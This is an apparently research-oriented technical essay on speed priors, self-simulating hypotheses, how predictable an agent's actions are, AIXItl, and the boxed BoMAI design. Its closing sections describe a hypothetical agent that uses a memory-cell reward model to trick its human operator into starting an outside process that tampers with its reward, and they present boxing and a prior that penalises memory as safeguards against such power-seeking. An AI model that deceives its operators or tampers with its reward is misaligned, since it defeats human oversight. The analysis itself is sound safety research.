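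Christiano adds that evidence might never remove the doubt. The agent is learning how its percepts depend on its input, and for that purpose the input could be anything. If the input were truly random, the agent would be right to assign zero probability to Models 1 and 2 always agreeing. An agent that starts with that probability at zero has to treat each new case of agreement as a coincidence.

He still expects the agent to end up with Model 2, and he considers it very fragile to rely on an AI behaving well because it has failed to realise something. One of his three reasons is that a good method of approximate inference wouldn't make this mistake, because confidence that shrinks exponentially with the number of unchecked computations would cause trouble everywhere. For example, if an agent halved its confidence in a short program for the digits of π for each digit it hadn't worked out,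 it would soon be almost certain that the program was wrong. A sensible agent gives a constant probability to the program being exactly right. If the agent gives Model 2 even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right throughout, Model 2 loses 10 bits once and keeps the other 9,990.

Christiano's next reason is that the agent may be able to observe its own hardware. Model 1 is then better only when the agent sees the signal without seeing the operations that produced it, which may be rare. Lastly, the agent's inference method may use the fact that an algorithm produces the agent's outputs, even if only to help with computation. The agent would then assign a positive probability to the two models being equivalent, and the evidence would eventually force it to accept Model 2.

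The point about inference seems the strongest of the three, because it applies to any agent that reasons well, whatever its sensors or design. It also means that this protection weakens as agents improve. A good theory of logical uncertainty, which Daniel and Jessica regard as the missing piece, would let an agent trust a simulation that it can't run. A speed prior would not make up for the lost protection, since in a physical world model it gives Model 2 almost no extra penalty.

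### Agents that predict their own actions

When an agent updates only on percepts, a hypothesis gains no weight by predicting the agent's actions, so the charge for simulating the agent remains. In a joint model of actions and percepts, predicting the actions correctly does add weight, which can offset the charge.

Take two joint models with the same correct account of the world. One runs the agent's algorithm, and the other treats the agent's actions as coin tosses. Under the Kt prior, the coin-tossing model in effect pays for a list of the agent's n actions, at b bits per action. The self-simulating model pays |h| bits for the agent's algorithm plus the logarithm of T(n), the total number of steps that the agent needs for its first n actions. Ignoring the time it takes to print a list, self-simulation pulls ahead when

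$$|h| + \log_2 T(n) < n\,b$$

The table gives the cost in bits for an agent with a 5,000-bit algorithm and two buttons, so that b = 1.

| Hypothesis about the actions | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Overtakes the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the actions | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | – |
| Self-simulation, T(n) = 10^9 · n^3 | 5,070 | 5,090 | after about 5,070 actions |
| Self-simulation, T(n) = 2^(n/2) | 10,000 | 505,000 | after 10,000 actions |
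| Self-simulation, T(n) = 2^(2n) | 25,000 | 2,005,000 | never |
| Self-simulation, T(n) = 2^(2^n) | about 10^3,010 | about 10^301,030 | never |

An agent with two buttons would have to at least double its total computation with every press to keep self-simulation less probable than the list indefinitely. An agent with 1,024 possible actions would have to multiply its total computation by at least 1,024 each time. No physical agent can do this for long. The machine that had been running since the Big Bang incurred a charge of 118 bits, which 118 correctly predicted presses offset.

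If the agent and its world together run in polynomial time, the theorems in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* apply to the whole history, including the actions. For a deterministic sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most twice the natural logarithm of one over its prior weight. Suppose a 5,000-bit program generates the agent and its world together and needs 10^9 · n^3 steps for the first n bits of the history. A predictor that uses the Kt prior then makes at most about 7,060 errors in the first million bits and about 7,100 in the first billion. The charge for time accounts for roughly 125 of the 7,060, and the rest comes from the length of the program.

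Learning to predict itself this well need not harm the agent, because under the evidential rule an exact self-simulation does not affect predictions about what would follow an untried action. The danger comes from a self-simulation that allows for a rare fault and predicts zero reward after it. Without a penalty on time, this program needed about 5,020 steps to outweigh the coin-tossing model on an untried action. If the agent takes 10^9 · n^3 computation steps and the coin-tossing model takes about n, the Kt prior adds a net penalty of about 55 bits. The dangerous program then outweighs the coin-tossing model after about 5,075 steps, a delay of one per cent.

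### Agents that compute a speed prior

The penalty works surprisingly well for an agent that computes its own speed prior by brute force, which may take far longer than polynomial time. Suppose the agent uses the FAST prior as a joint prior over its actions and percepts. By the bound from Filan and colleagues, the weight missing after k phases of the calculation is at most 2^(−k). To be sure that this weight is less than a fraction ε of the total S(x) for the history x, the agent has to continue until 2^k is about 1/(εS(x)), which takes at least roughly that many steps.

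A program h that simulates the agent step by step has to repeat this calculation, so its own running time t is also at least about 1/(εS(x)). Its weight is therefore

$$\frac{2^{-2|h|}}{t} \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon\, 2^{-2|h|}\, S(x)$$

Exact self-simulation can have at most about ε · 2^(−2|h|) of the total weight. For a 50-bit program and a tolerance of 1%, this is about one part in 10^32. Correct predictions don't raise this limit. When the agent's actions are hard to predict, S(x) falls, which normally increases the credit for predicting them. But a lower S(x) also means the agent has to run longer, so the charge for repeating its calculation rises at least as fast.

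The bound ignores constant factors and a delay of one turn. To print the history so far, h has to repeat only the calculations behind past actions, which were done before the latest action and percept. If the agent gave that latest turn probability q, the bound rises by a factor of 1/q. Even if q were one in a million, the bound for the 50-bit program would be only about one part in 10^26.

The margin is much larger with the Kt prior. By the formula in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, if a 20-bit program prints the history in a million steps, computing the prior to within 1% takes up to about 2 × 10^14 phases. The charge for a program that repeated a calculation of that length would be about 2 × 10^14 bits. Nobody could run such an agent, though, because the number of steps has more than 60 trillion digits.

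Practical approximations lose this protection because they take far less computation. Suppose a neural network imitates the prior after training on data that a short program generated. A hypothesis could predict the network's outputs by storing all of its parameters, which might take trillions of bits, or by containing the short training program and repeating the training. If training took 10^26 steps, the charge for repeating it is 86 bits. In a joint model, the hypothesis would soon make up for that charge by predicting the network's outputs. The charge for simulating an agent is therefore largest mainly for agents that nobody can build.

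Suppressing self-simulations would also have a drawback, because a hypothesis about a world that contains an exact copy of the agent has to run the agent's algorithm too. For the brute-force agent, the FAST prior almost eliminates both kinds of hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues want an agent's hypotheses to include the agent itself, so that it can justify cooperating with such a copy in a prisoner's dilemma. They make this possible by using reflective oracles, which don't account for running time.

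Despite the bound on exact self-simulation, the brute-force agent can predict its own actions with only about log n errors if some program prints the combined history of agent and world in polynomial time. Step-by-step simulations of the agent have almost none of the weight, so these predictions must come from other programs that produce the agent's actions faster than the agent does.

If no program prints the history in polynomial time, the theorems give no guarantee, but this isn't evidence that the predictor will fail. The sequences that defeat a predictor always continue with the symbol it considers less likely. An agent chooses the action it expects to bring the most reward, and it has no general reason to choose the one it least expected. Wyeth and Hutter treat joint AIXI's actions as if an adversary chose them, because they lack a guarantee. They add that reflective oracles make this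 pessimistic assumption unnecessary, since the agent is then one of its own hypotheses. An ordinary computer can approximate at least one reflective oracle with answers that eventually settle, but the resulting agent still has no limit on its computation.

An action can also be much simpler than the calculation behind it. In the two-button world, an agent might spend exponentially more time on each turn and always conclude that it should press 1. The charge for simulating that agent step by step would keep growing, but a program of a few bits that prints 1 forever would predict every press.

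## Looking for cheaper ways to predict the agent

Making self-simulation take a lot of computation, or cutting it off with a time budget, doesn't stop hypotheses from encoding the agent's actions, because they may be able to get the actions with less computation.

Some work on prediction seems to rule out predicting the agent with less computation. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) proves that any general method for predicting decisions made within T steps must sometimes take more than T steps. If a method always finished in time, a decision-maker could apply it to itself, do the opposite, and still finish within T steps, so the method would be wrong. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, make the stronger conjecture that a universal computer, even with unlimited time, can typically reproduce what a process does only by running an almost exact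 copy of it. They could not settle the conjecture, and they allow for exceptions, such as processes with obvious inefficiencies that a computer can skip.

Neither idea rules out predicting a particular agent with little computation. Lloyd's theorem is about methods that work for every decision-maker, and Krumm and Müller's conjecture is about computers that reproduce a process on every possible input. But a hypothesis only has to match one agent's actions in the one history that happens. Lloyd notes that some decision-makers are always predictable.

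### A thousand identical choices

Suppose an agent has gone left 1,000 times in a row. The table compares three ways to predict those choices, using assumed lengths and times. The calculations in this section are illustrations based on published definitions, not published results. The simulation is the one used earlier, with a 5,000-bit algorithm that needs 10^9 · n^3 steps for n actions.

| Hypothesis about the actions | Length | Steps | Levin cost | Penalty under the FAST prior |
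|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit: print "left" forever | 20 bits | 1,000 | 30 bits | 50 bits |
| List: copy out 1,000 stored actions | 1,020 bits | 2,000 | 1,031 bits | 2,051 bits |
| Full simulation of the agent | 5,000 bits | 10^18 | 5,060 bits | 10,060 bits |

Under the Kt prior, the habit's total is 5,030 bits lower than the simulation's, and only 50 of those bits come from running time. If the agent's algorithm were as short as 50 bits, the simulation's total would still be 110 bits.

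No penalty on running time can remove the habit, because any program that prints 1,000 actions needs at least 1,000 steps, and the habit needs hardly more. Replacing the logarithm with a much steeper function of time would reduce the weight of every slower hypothesis more than the habit's. A program that reads the agent's actions as input has no speed advantage either, since it also needs at least one step per action.

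The habit also reverses the most encouraging result for world models that contain the agent's computer. In a coarse model of a room, the hypothesis that uses the agent's input was 4,930 bits ahead, assuming that generating the agent's actions takes 5,000 bits. If the agent always goes left, generating its actions takes only 20 bits. Connecting the input still takes 100 bits, so the hypothesis that ignores the input is now 80 bits ahead. Neither hypothesis runs the agent's algorithm, so a speed prior penalizes them almost equally.

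Few agents repeat themselves perfectly. If 10 of the 1,000 choices were "right", a program would need about 78 more bits to specify which ones, because there are about 2^78 ways to choose 10 steps out of 1,000. In the room, those ten exceptions would roughly cancel the 80-bit lead. Predicting with a probabilistic habit, such as "left 99% of the time", loses about as many bits. The Kt prior learns such habits too. Leike shows that its probabilities come arbitrarily close to the true ones on all but a share of steps that shrinks toward zero.

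### Rules that state the agent's goal

Some agents act differently from day to day but always pursue the same goal. A hypothesis can predict such an agent with the rule "the agent takes the action that brings the most reward". This rule takes little computation because the hypothesis already contains a model of the world, which it needs to predict percepts. A learning agent may spend nearly all its computation searching for such a model, whereas the hypothesis can plan with the one it has. Once the agent has learned how its world works, the hypothesis will usually predict its actions correctly.

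The rule might take 40 bits, since the reward is already labelled in every percept. Planning ten steps ahead with two actions means running the world model about a thousand times per choice, which adds about 10 bits to the Levin cost. Listing the agent's early mistakes adds about 85 bits if it chose wrongly in 30 of the first 100 steps and never again. The total would then be about 135 bits, compared with 5,060 bits for simulating the agent.

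A rule of this kind works just as well in a hypothesis that is wrong about the actions the agent avoids. In the left/right example, a short program could explain the agent's choices of left by using such a rule and setting the payment for right to 0.

### Lists and lookup tables

Stored lists came up in a forum discussion of a different problem. In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) proposed using the Solomonoff prior to guess which mathematical statements are provable, treating the answers as bits of a sequence. The retraction concerns an unproved claim about which patterns the prior would pick up. Charlie Steiner commented that judging programs by speed alone selects a lookup table that stores all the answers. A table of N answers has length proportional to N. The shortest general program needs only about log N bits, but its running time grows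 faster than any computable function. Steiner concluded that if programs are penalized by the sum of a function of length and a function of time, the table eventually beats brute-force search, unless the penalty rises extremely fast with length or extremely slowly with time. cousin_it replied that the speed prior's combination, length plus the logarithm of time, seemed acceptable but might not be the best choice.

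Under that combination, the table scores better than the search if the search time grows faster than 2^N. The time needed to search for proofs grows that fast, but no physical agent's computation time does for long, so a table of its actions eventually scores worse than self-simulation. Where the agent has a habit, a hypothesis that encodes the habit scores better than the table from the start.

Together, the lists also predict the next action no better than a coin toss, because for every list that continues with "left", there is an equally long one that continues with "right". Length alone also rules out lists that replace the agent's input. Each binary choice adds one bit to the list but nothing to the program "return the input", so after 1,000 choices the list's weight has fallen by a factor of 2^1,000 relative to the program's.

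A table that stores an action for each situation doesn't have this weakness. If an agent keeps meeting the same 100 situations and always acts the same way in each, a table of 100 bits predicts every later choice. With 40 bits for the code that looks up the answers, the table overtakes coin-tossing after about 140 choices. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a forum post about a scheme inspired by Solomonoff induction, describes the same effect in mathematical prediction. Programs gain by memorizing answers even when each bit of length is penalized more heavily, because one memorized fact can improve many later predictions. If each of the agent table's 140 bits counted three times, while coin-tossing still lost one bit per choice, the table would overtake coin-tossing after about 420 choices.

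### Copies of the agent with a smaller budget

An exact self-simulation can't finish within the agent's own time budget, but a copy of the agent that searches less might. In phase n of universal search, a program h gets 2^(n−|h|) steps. If h is a copy of the search that stops at an earlier phase m, it may need about 2^m steps, so it finishes only if

$$2^m \le 2^{\,n-|h|}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m \le n-|h|$$

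The copy's budget must therefore be smaller than the agent's by a factor of 2^|h|. If the agent searches up to phase 70, a 50-bit copy can search only up to phase 20.

The copy predicts the agent correctly if the 50 extra phases don't change the agent's decision. But in that case, the program that determines the decision has a Levin cost of at most 20 bits, and a hypothesis could contain that program directly. This would take at most 20 bits, instead of 50 bits for a search that first finds the program.

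A smaller copy is worthwhile when the agent keeps facing new tasks. Suppose the agent has solved 100 tasks, each with a different 20-bit program. A hypothesis that stores all the solutions needs 2,000 bits. A 50-bit copy that finds each solution by searching up to phase 20 takes about 2 × 10^8 steps in total, so its Levin cost is about 78 bits.

A designer could also make the agent decide with less computation than it has available. *Predictable Exploration*, a forum post, considers this for agents based on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve the longer they run. If an agent decides using an inductor that has run only briefly, agents that have run theirs for longer can predict it. Deciding this way also makes the agent less intelligent, so the post proposes using the short run to choose a general policy and a longer run to supply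 the beliefs that the policy responds to. A hypothesis could then reproduce the choice of policy exactly by repeating only the short run.

The other way to save time is to compress the results of a long search into a fast approximation. *Limits to legibility* describes how the Go program AlphaGo combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that immediately estimates how promising a position is. A network like this might predict most of a searcher's moves without searching. A speed prior over programs would gain little from it, because leaving out a search of 100,000 positions per move would save about 17 bits, while storing a million parameters of 8 bits each would add 8 million bits.

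It's different for an agent whose hypotheses are neural networks of a fixed size, because using some of the parameters to imitate the agent's search doesn't make the hypothesis any longer. A limit on computation per prediction then rules out running the search but still allows the network to imitate it.

A speed prior gives high weight to approximations that are both short and fast. Suppose a 300-bit rule of thumb predicts 99% of an agent's binary choices. Correcting its errors takes about 81 bits per thousand choices. After 1,000 choices the total is about 390 bits, compared with 5,060 for the full simulation. The simulation makes no errors, but the rule's total stays lower for about 59,000 choices.

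### Percepts that reveal the coming action

A hypothesis doesn't have to work out the agent's next action if the percepts already show it. Suppose the two-button world has a screen on which someone displays a reliable forecast of each press. Besides "return the input", the agent now has the hypothesis "return the number on the screen". Both programs are very short and take almost no time to run. Both must also predict the screen itself, which is equally hard for each. Without the screen, a hypothesis that ignored the input had to generate the agent's presses itself, which could take thousands of bits. The forecaster now does that work outside the hypothesis, so no prior penalizes the hypothesis for it.

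Such a forecaster is possible in principle. Scott Aaronson notes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that theorems like Lloyd's don't stop one party from predicting another, because the predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the party it predicts. He also describes forecasts that stay hidden until afterwards, in a sealed envelope or an encrypted message whose key arrives later. The agent's hypotheses can't read a hidden forecast before the action. Newcomb's problem is an intermediate case. The forum post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* writes it as a short program that runs the agent's own code to decide what to put in the boxes. If the boxes were transparent, their contents would show the agent what it was about to do.

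An agent can respond to a visible forecast by doing the opposite. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* discusses a device designed to act against any prediction it receives. No amount of computing power would let a forecaster show such a device a correct forecast. This doesn't make the device hard to predict, since "the opposite of the number on the screen" is only a few bits longer than "the number on the screen". Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish prediction by an observer outside the universe, which determinism makes possible in principle, from prediction by a system inside it. An agent's own hypotheses count as inside, because the agent can consult their predictions before it acts.

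### An agent that defies its own predictions

The agent can therefore respond to its own predictor as Ismael's device responds to the forecast, by always taking the action to which its hypotheses assign the lowest probability. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The same construction shows that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, and a predictor that gives probabilities does no better against it than random guessing. Legg notes that similar results hold for complexity measures that account for running time, as long as reversing a bit takes little computation. A computable speed prior therefore can't learn to predict an agent that acts this way.

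The agent is still easy to describe, because the program that generates the sequence is only a constant number of bits longer than the predictor. An outsider with more computing power could therefore predict every action. A stronger predictor of this kind always exists. As the forum post *Glass box learners want to be black box* notes, no computable predictor learns to do as well as every other computable predictor on all sequences.

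An agent that defies every prediction loses a great deal of reward. In the two-button world, an agent that always pressed the less expected button would press each about half the time and collect about 500 in 1,000 steps instead of 1,000. Garrabrant analyses this agent with a logical inductor in the talk *What would I do?*. If the agent went left too often, the inductor would learn to predict left, and the agent would switch to going right. The agent's choices end up appearing random, though Garrabrant adds that it may go left many times in a row before the balance returns.

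A milder version defies only nearly certain predictions. If the agent gives an action a probability below ε, it takes that action, and otherwise it does what looks best. Garrabrant shows that in a simple game where left always wins and right wins half the time, this agent settles on going left with probability 1 − ε. In the two-button world with ε at 1%, it would lose about 10 of every 1,000 units of reward. Agents that rely on proofs have an equivalent rule, which *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls playing chicken with the universe. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it takes that action immediately. *Musings on Exploration* explains that such rules are meant to keep bad guesses about untried actions from persisting.

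Under the milder rule, the agent's hypotheses can still encode its habits. "Left with probability 1 − ε" is as short and fast as "always left", and it describes the agent's behaviour well. The rule only prevents complete certainty and makes the agent occasionally try the other action.

The agent loses less by deviating if ε shrinks over time, but not every schedule works. *Density zero exploration* points out that an agent with a fixed ε never gets closer to acting optimally. If it deviates with probability 2^(−n) on step n, it does get closer, but the probabilities add up to only 1, so it deviates just once in total on average. With probability 1/n, it deviates about 7 times in the first 1,000 steps and 14 times in the first million, and never stops. This schedule can still fail if the important decisions are rare. If they come only on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent deviates on average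 only once across all of them.

Unpredictability can also be a disadvantage in itself. *Predictable Exploration* observes that an agent that deviates unpredictably learns what happens when it takes an action by surprise. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box depend on what the predictor expected, so the agent learns little about what would happen if it took the same action predictably. A commenter on the post adds that defying all predictions also prevents useful ones, such as a prisoner's dilemma partner's prediction that the agent will cooperate.

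### Random and pseudorandom actions

If a physical process such as radioactive decay determines some of the agent's choices, no program can predict them. A hypothesis that generates the agent's actions then incurs a one-bit penalty for each fair coin toss, whatever the prior. A hypothesis that takes the actions as input avoids this penalty because its input includes the result of the toss. So when the agent updates only on percepts, and the percepts depend on its actions, each toss shifts weight towards hypotheses that use the agent's real output.

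Random choices can offset Model 2's advantage even in Christiano's universe, where Model 2 computes the agent's output from physics and has a 10,000-bit advantage over Model 1, which uses the input. If the agent's choices depend on truly random events inside the sealed box, Model 2 has to include the results of those events and Model 1 doesn't. Model 1 catches up after about 10,000 binary choices if each is decided by a fair coin toss, or after about 124,000 if the agent deviates at random on only 1% of them. The results must not appear in the percepts before the action, because if they did, Model 2 could use them as it would use a forecast.

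Random actions have a weaker effect in a joint model. Every joint hypothesis has to predict them, and none can do better than chance, so simulating the agent neither helps nor hurts on those steps.

Computers usually replace true randomness with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a short random string, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose an agent uses a generator with 2,000 bits of code, a 128-bit seed and 1,000 steps of computation per binary choice. After a million choices, a hypothesis that contains the generator and the seed has a Levin cost of about 2,158 bits, compared with more than a million for one that lists the choices. The generator hypothesis is short and fast, so a speed prior gives it a high weight. A predictor that used the exact Kt prior would make at most about 3,000 errors in the million choices.

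Finding the hypothesis is much harder than stating it. Trying all 2^128 seeds at a rate of 10^18 per second would take about 10 trillion years. The FAST prior doesn't avoid this problem. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* shows that the prior is computable in polynomial time along such a sequence, but the bound on that time contains the factor 2^(2|p|), which is about 10^1,281 for this 2,128-bit program.

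*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) makes this gap between stating and finding precise. It compares two measures of how much information an endless sequence contains per symbol. The first is the length of the shortest program that prints the beginning of the sequence in polynomial time, divided by the number of symbols printed. The second is based on a gambler who bets on each next symbol at odds set by a number s. The odds are fair at s = 1 and get worse as s decreases. The measure is the lowest s at which some polynomial-time strategy can still win an unlimited amount. Without a time limit, the two measures are always equal.

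With the limit, they can differ by almost 1 if one-way functions exist. Some sequences then have programs that need hardly any bits per symbol, but no efficient gambler can predict these sequences much better than coin tosses. The seeds in these constructions have to grow with the sequence, because a gambler could have a fixed seed built in. Nandakumar and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that a gap of this kind for sequences that are easy to sample implies that a weaker form of one-way function exists.

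Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist exactly when no efficient algorithm can find the length of the shortest fast program for nearly all strings. An efficient method that reliably recognized when an agent's past actions have a short, fast explanation would therefore break most of modern cryptography. Voitovych and colleagues cannot efficiently continue a given history with their universal simulator because of the same kind of hardness.

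A pseudorandom generator can therefore hide an agent's choices from its hypotheses when the agent has limited computation to search for them, but not from an exact speed prior. It also can't hide the choices from Model 2, which simulates the agent's computer with the seed already in memory. It doesn't help an agent that has read its own memory either, because the agent's percepts then include the seed, and every hypothesis that predicts those percepts must already contain it.

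## Harsher penalties and hard limits

The Kt prior's penalty for running time is only tens of bits, even for a hypothesis that runs the agent's whole algorithm. A designer could increase the penalty, or refuse to run any hypothesis beyond a fixed number of steps. Either change might remove the hypotheses that simulate the agent, but wouldn't affect those that encode a habit, which take almost no time to run. Either might also remove hypotheses that simulate other things in the agent's world that take a lot of computation.

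### Four ways to charge for time

A program that runs for t steps could lose any of these numbers of bits:

$$\log_2 t \qquad\quad c\,\log_2 t \qquad\quad \lambda t \qquad\quad 0 \text{ if } t \le L,\ \text{otherwise } \infty$$

This comparison is an illustration with assumed running times, not a published result. An agent spends 1,000 one-second turns in a room. A coarse model that predicts people by rules of thumb takes 10^6 steps per turn. Simulating a desktop computer takes 10^10, and simulating a person accurately takes 10^15. The agent's own algorithm also averages 10^15. The table sets c at 10, λ at one bit per billion steps and L at 10^15 steps.

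| What the hypothesis simulates | Total steps | log₂ t | 10 log₂ t | λt | Limit L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room, with rules of thumb for people | 10^9 | 30 bits | 299 bits | 1 bit | allowed |
| The room and a desktop computer | 10^13 | 43 bits | 432 bits | 10,000 bits | allowed |
| The room and a person | 10^18 | 60 bits | 598 bits | 1 billion bits | excluded |
| The room and a copy of the agent | 10^18 | 60 bits | 598 bits | 1 billion bits | excluded |
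| The room and the agent itself | 10^18 | 60 bits | 598 bits | 1 billion bits | excluded |

The last three rows are identical because a charge that depends only on running time can't depend on whose computation it is.

Better predictions can make up for a penalty. Suppose a simulation of the person predicts each turn one bit better than the rules of thumb do. Leaving program length aside, the simulation catches up after 30 turns under the logarithmic penalty and after 299 turns under a penalty ten times as large. But under the proportional penalty, it falls another million bits behind on every turn.

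Self-simulation can catch up in the same way in a joint model. In the earlier example, it overtook a list of the agent's actions after about 5,070 presses. Multiplying the penalty by 10 delays the overtaking to about 5,670 presses, and multiplying it by 100 delays it to about 12,000. A proportional penalty of one bit per billion steps prevents it.

The proportional penalty can sometimes remove simulations of the agent while keeping simulations of other people. A simulation that takes T steps per turn and improves predictions by b bits per turn survives in the long run only if b is greater than λT. With two buttons, simulating the agent improves predictions by at most one bit per turn, whereas simulating a talkative person might improve them by 50. If both simulations take 10^15 steps per turn, any λ between 1 and 50 bits per 10^15 steps removes the simulation of the agent and keeps the simulation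 of the person. If the agent updates on percepts alone, simulating the agent gives no predictive advantage over a rival hypothesis that reads the input. Even a very low λ then removes the self-simulation eventually, provided that the rival doesn't simulate the agent too.

But the designer would have to choose the rate before knowing what the world contains. A rate that removes the agent from the hypotheses would also remove a person whose simulation improves predictions by only half a bit per turn. No rate can remove the agent and keep an exact copy of it in the same situation, because a hypothesis that runs the algorithm to predict the copy gets the agent's own action without further computation.

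A proportional penalty also undermines learning. Multiplying the logarithmic penalty by a constant still leaves an error bound of order log n in a deterministic world that runs in polynomial time. But if a proportional penalty lowers the true program's log weight by a tenth of a bit every turn, the bound allows errors on 14% of turns forever.

A fixed limit on total running time would eventually exclude every program, since even the fastest needs at least one step per turn. Practical limits therefore have to apply to each turn separately.

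### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI, named after its limits on time, t, and length, l. Before defining it, Hutter considers a simpler design that keeps AIXI's planning rule but averages only over world models of at most l bits that run within t steps. Many problems fit within such limits. Hutter gives two examples of environments that may not: strategic games, where the environment includes an opponent whose moves are hard to calculate, and the chemistry of biomolecules. A hard limit could exclude these parts of the world together with the agent.

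Hutter sets this design aside for a different reason. It takes about 2^l times as long as an agent that already has the right model and plans by brute force. In chess, it would be guaranteed to beat only players who search every line of play within a reasonable time, and they are very weak.

AIXItl therefore applies the limits to policies, which are programs that choose actions. Each policy outputs an action together with a number, its claim about how much reward it will collect. AIXItl works as follows:

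1. It checks every string of a given length, l_P, to see whether it is a proof that some policy never overstates its expected reward, and keeps the policies with such proofs.
2. It discards policies longer than l bits.
3. On each turn, it runs every remaining policy for at most t steps. A policy that doesn't finish gets a claim of zero.
4. It takes the action proposed by the policy with the highest claim.

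Hutter's theorem states that AIXItl's claims are at least as high as those of any policy that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. Each turn takes on the order of 2^l · t steps, as it does for the agent in Jessica's example. The proof search comes first and takes about l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, or 10^307 for proofs of 1,000 bits. Hutter points out that a policy may produce good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them, and AIXItl gives such a policy no credit.

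Under these definitions, AIXItl doesn't exclude any hypothesis about the world. A policy overstates its reward if it claims more than its expected reward under the full Solomonoff mixture, which still contains slow programs and programs that ignore the agent's output. The time limit restricts only what a policy can establish about these programs. To claim the bonus that Christiano's Model 3 predicts for an arbitrary string, a policy would have to show that Model 3 reproduces the history. It doesn't have time to run Model 3's simulation of the universe, although a proof about a program can be much shorter than a run of it. A policy does have time to run false hypotheses that are fast.

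### AIXItl inside its own world

Soares argued that a predictor with hard limits rules out its own world. Soares also used two games to examine what happens when AIXItl runs on a robot inside its environment. The failures in these games have a different cause.

In one game, a robot called Rob carries goods worth $1 and another, Omega, carries goods worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's memory show that Rob has committed itself to handing over its goods. If Rob runs AIXItl, it never gets the $100, however generous the limits are and however often it plays. AIXItl controls what goes into Rob's output register but not the registers that hold its own program. Omega has four states, so an accurate model of it fits easily within a time limit. Uncomputable AIXI would fail as well. Changing the prior can't help, because AIXItl has no action that would make the commitment.

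One commenter suggested wrapping AIXItl in a larger program that backs it up, runs its output as a new program for Rob, and then restores the backup. Rob could then arrange its registers as Omega requires. Soares replied to such proposals that AIXItl was supposed to outperform every algorithm within the same limits, but loses this property once it is part of its environment, with or without such additions.

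Soares's other game involves the heat that computation gives off. Rob and Omega each get 2 if both cooperate. Rob could get 3 and leave Omega with 0 by exploiting it, but only after a calculation large enough to warm Rob's hardware. Omega therefore defects whenever Rob heats up, and both get 1. AIXItl runs its enormous set of policies on every turn and can't consider pausing, so Omega always defects.

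The agent's percepts in this game fit the rule "Omega always defects" perfectly. The rule is short and fast, but it wrongly predicts what would happen if Rob stayed cool. It assumes that the agent always computes heavily but doesn't simulate any of that computation, so even the harshest penalty on running time doesn't eliminate it.

### A penalty designed to exclude dangerous world models

The closest worked attempt to exclude a class of hypotheses by penalizing resource use is *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020). The paper addresses the concern that a capable agent might seize power to control its own reward. It proposes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends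 the episode, and the agent receives zero reward for any remaining steps. BoMAI maximizes reward only within the current episode, so it gains nothing from anything it causes outside the room.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable world model and plans with it. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from doing so, and the probability of a handover tends to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, if its hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy.

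The room alone doesn't determine which world model BoMAI will use. In one model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in another it is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. Both models predict the same reward as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But an agent that plans with the memory-cell model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell. Much like an action-encoding hypothesis and its rival, the two models make the same predictions about everything that has happened but different predictions about something the agent has never tried.

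Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. They want a prior under which BoMAI eventually uses only benign models.

### From time to memory

Cohen's first draft, which he posted online for comment, penalized models for computation time. It multiplied a model's weight by a constant β below 1 for each step of computation the model was allowed per episode, so the weight fell exponentially with the number of steps allowed.

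The draft penalized each model only once, for its limit per episode, so that a model could run forever and keep its prior weight. Under an ordinary speed prior, a program's weight keeps falling as its total running time grows, so every infinite sequence, including the true one, has probability zero. A predictor that averages over all programs still performs well, as the bounds for the Kt prior show. BoMAI, however, relies on one model at a time, and the proof that its choice converges to the truth requires the true model to have a positive prior weight. Cohen found that each departure from the standard theory, the speed prior and the reliance on one model, was manageable alone, but that the two together broke the proof.

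Paul Christiano found a way around the penalty. If physically simulating one episode takes at least 10^15 steps, the accurate model loses about 1.4 trillion bits even with β at 0.999. But the draft penalized only the computation used to run a model, not the computation that wrote the model's code. A short program could therefore compute the results of every possible sequence of actions for the first N episodes and write them into a lookup table. Specifying N takes few bits even when N is astronomically large, so the penalty would have no effect until N was too large for a trillion-bit program to specify. Cohen accepted that this was a serious problem and changed the prior.

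The published version charges for memory. Each world model is a machine with two work tapes. One has ℓ cells and is always available, while the other is unlimited but can move only between episodes. If the machine has S internal states, and N_S machines have that many, its prior weight is

$$w(\nu) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\;\beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S}$$

With β at 2^(−10), each extra cell adds a 10-bit penalty. Nothing leaves the room during an episode, so a benign model can wait until the episode ends to update the outside world, using the unlimited tape, which carries no penalty. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode, which takes extra cells.

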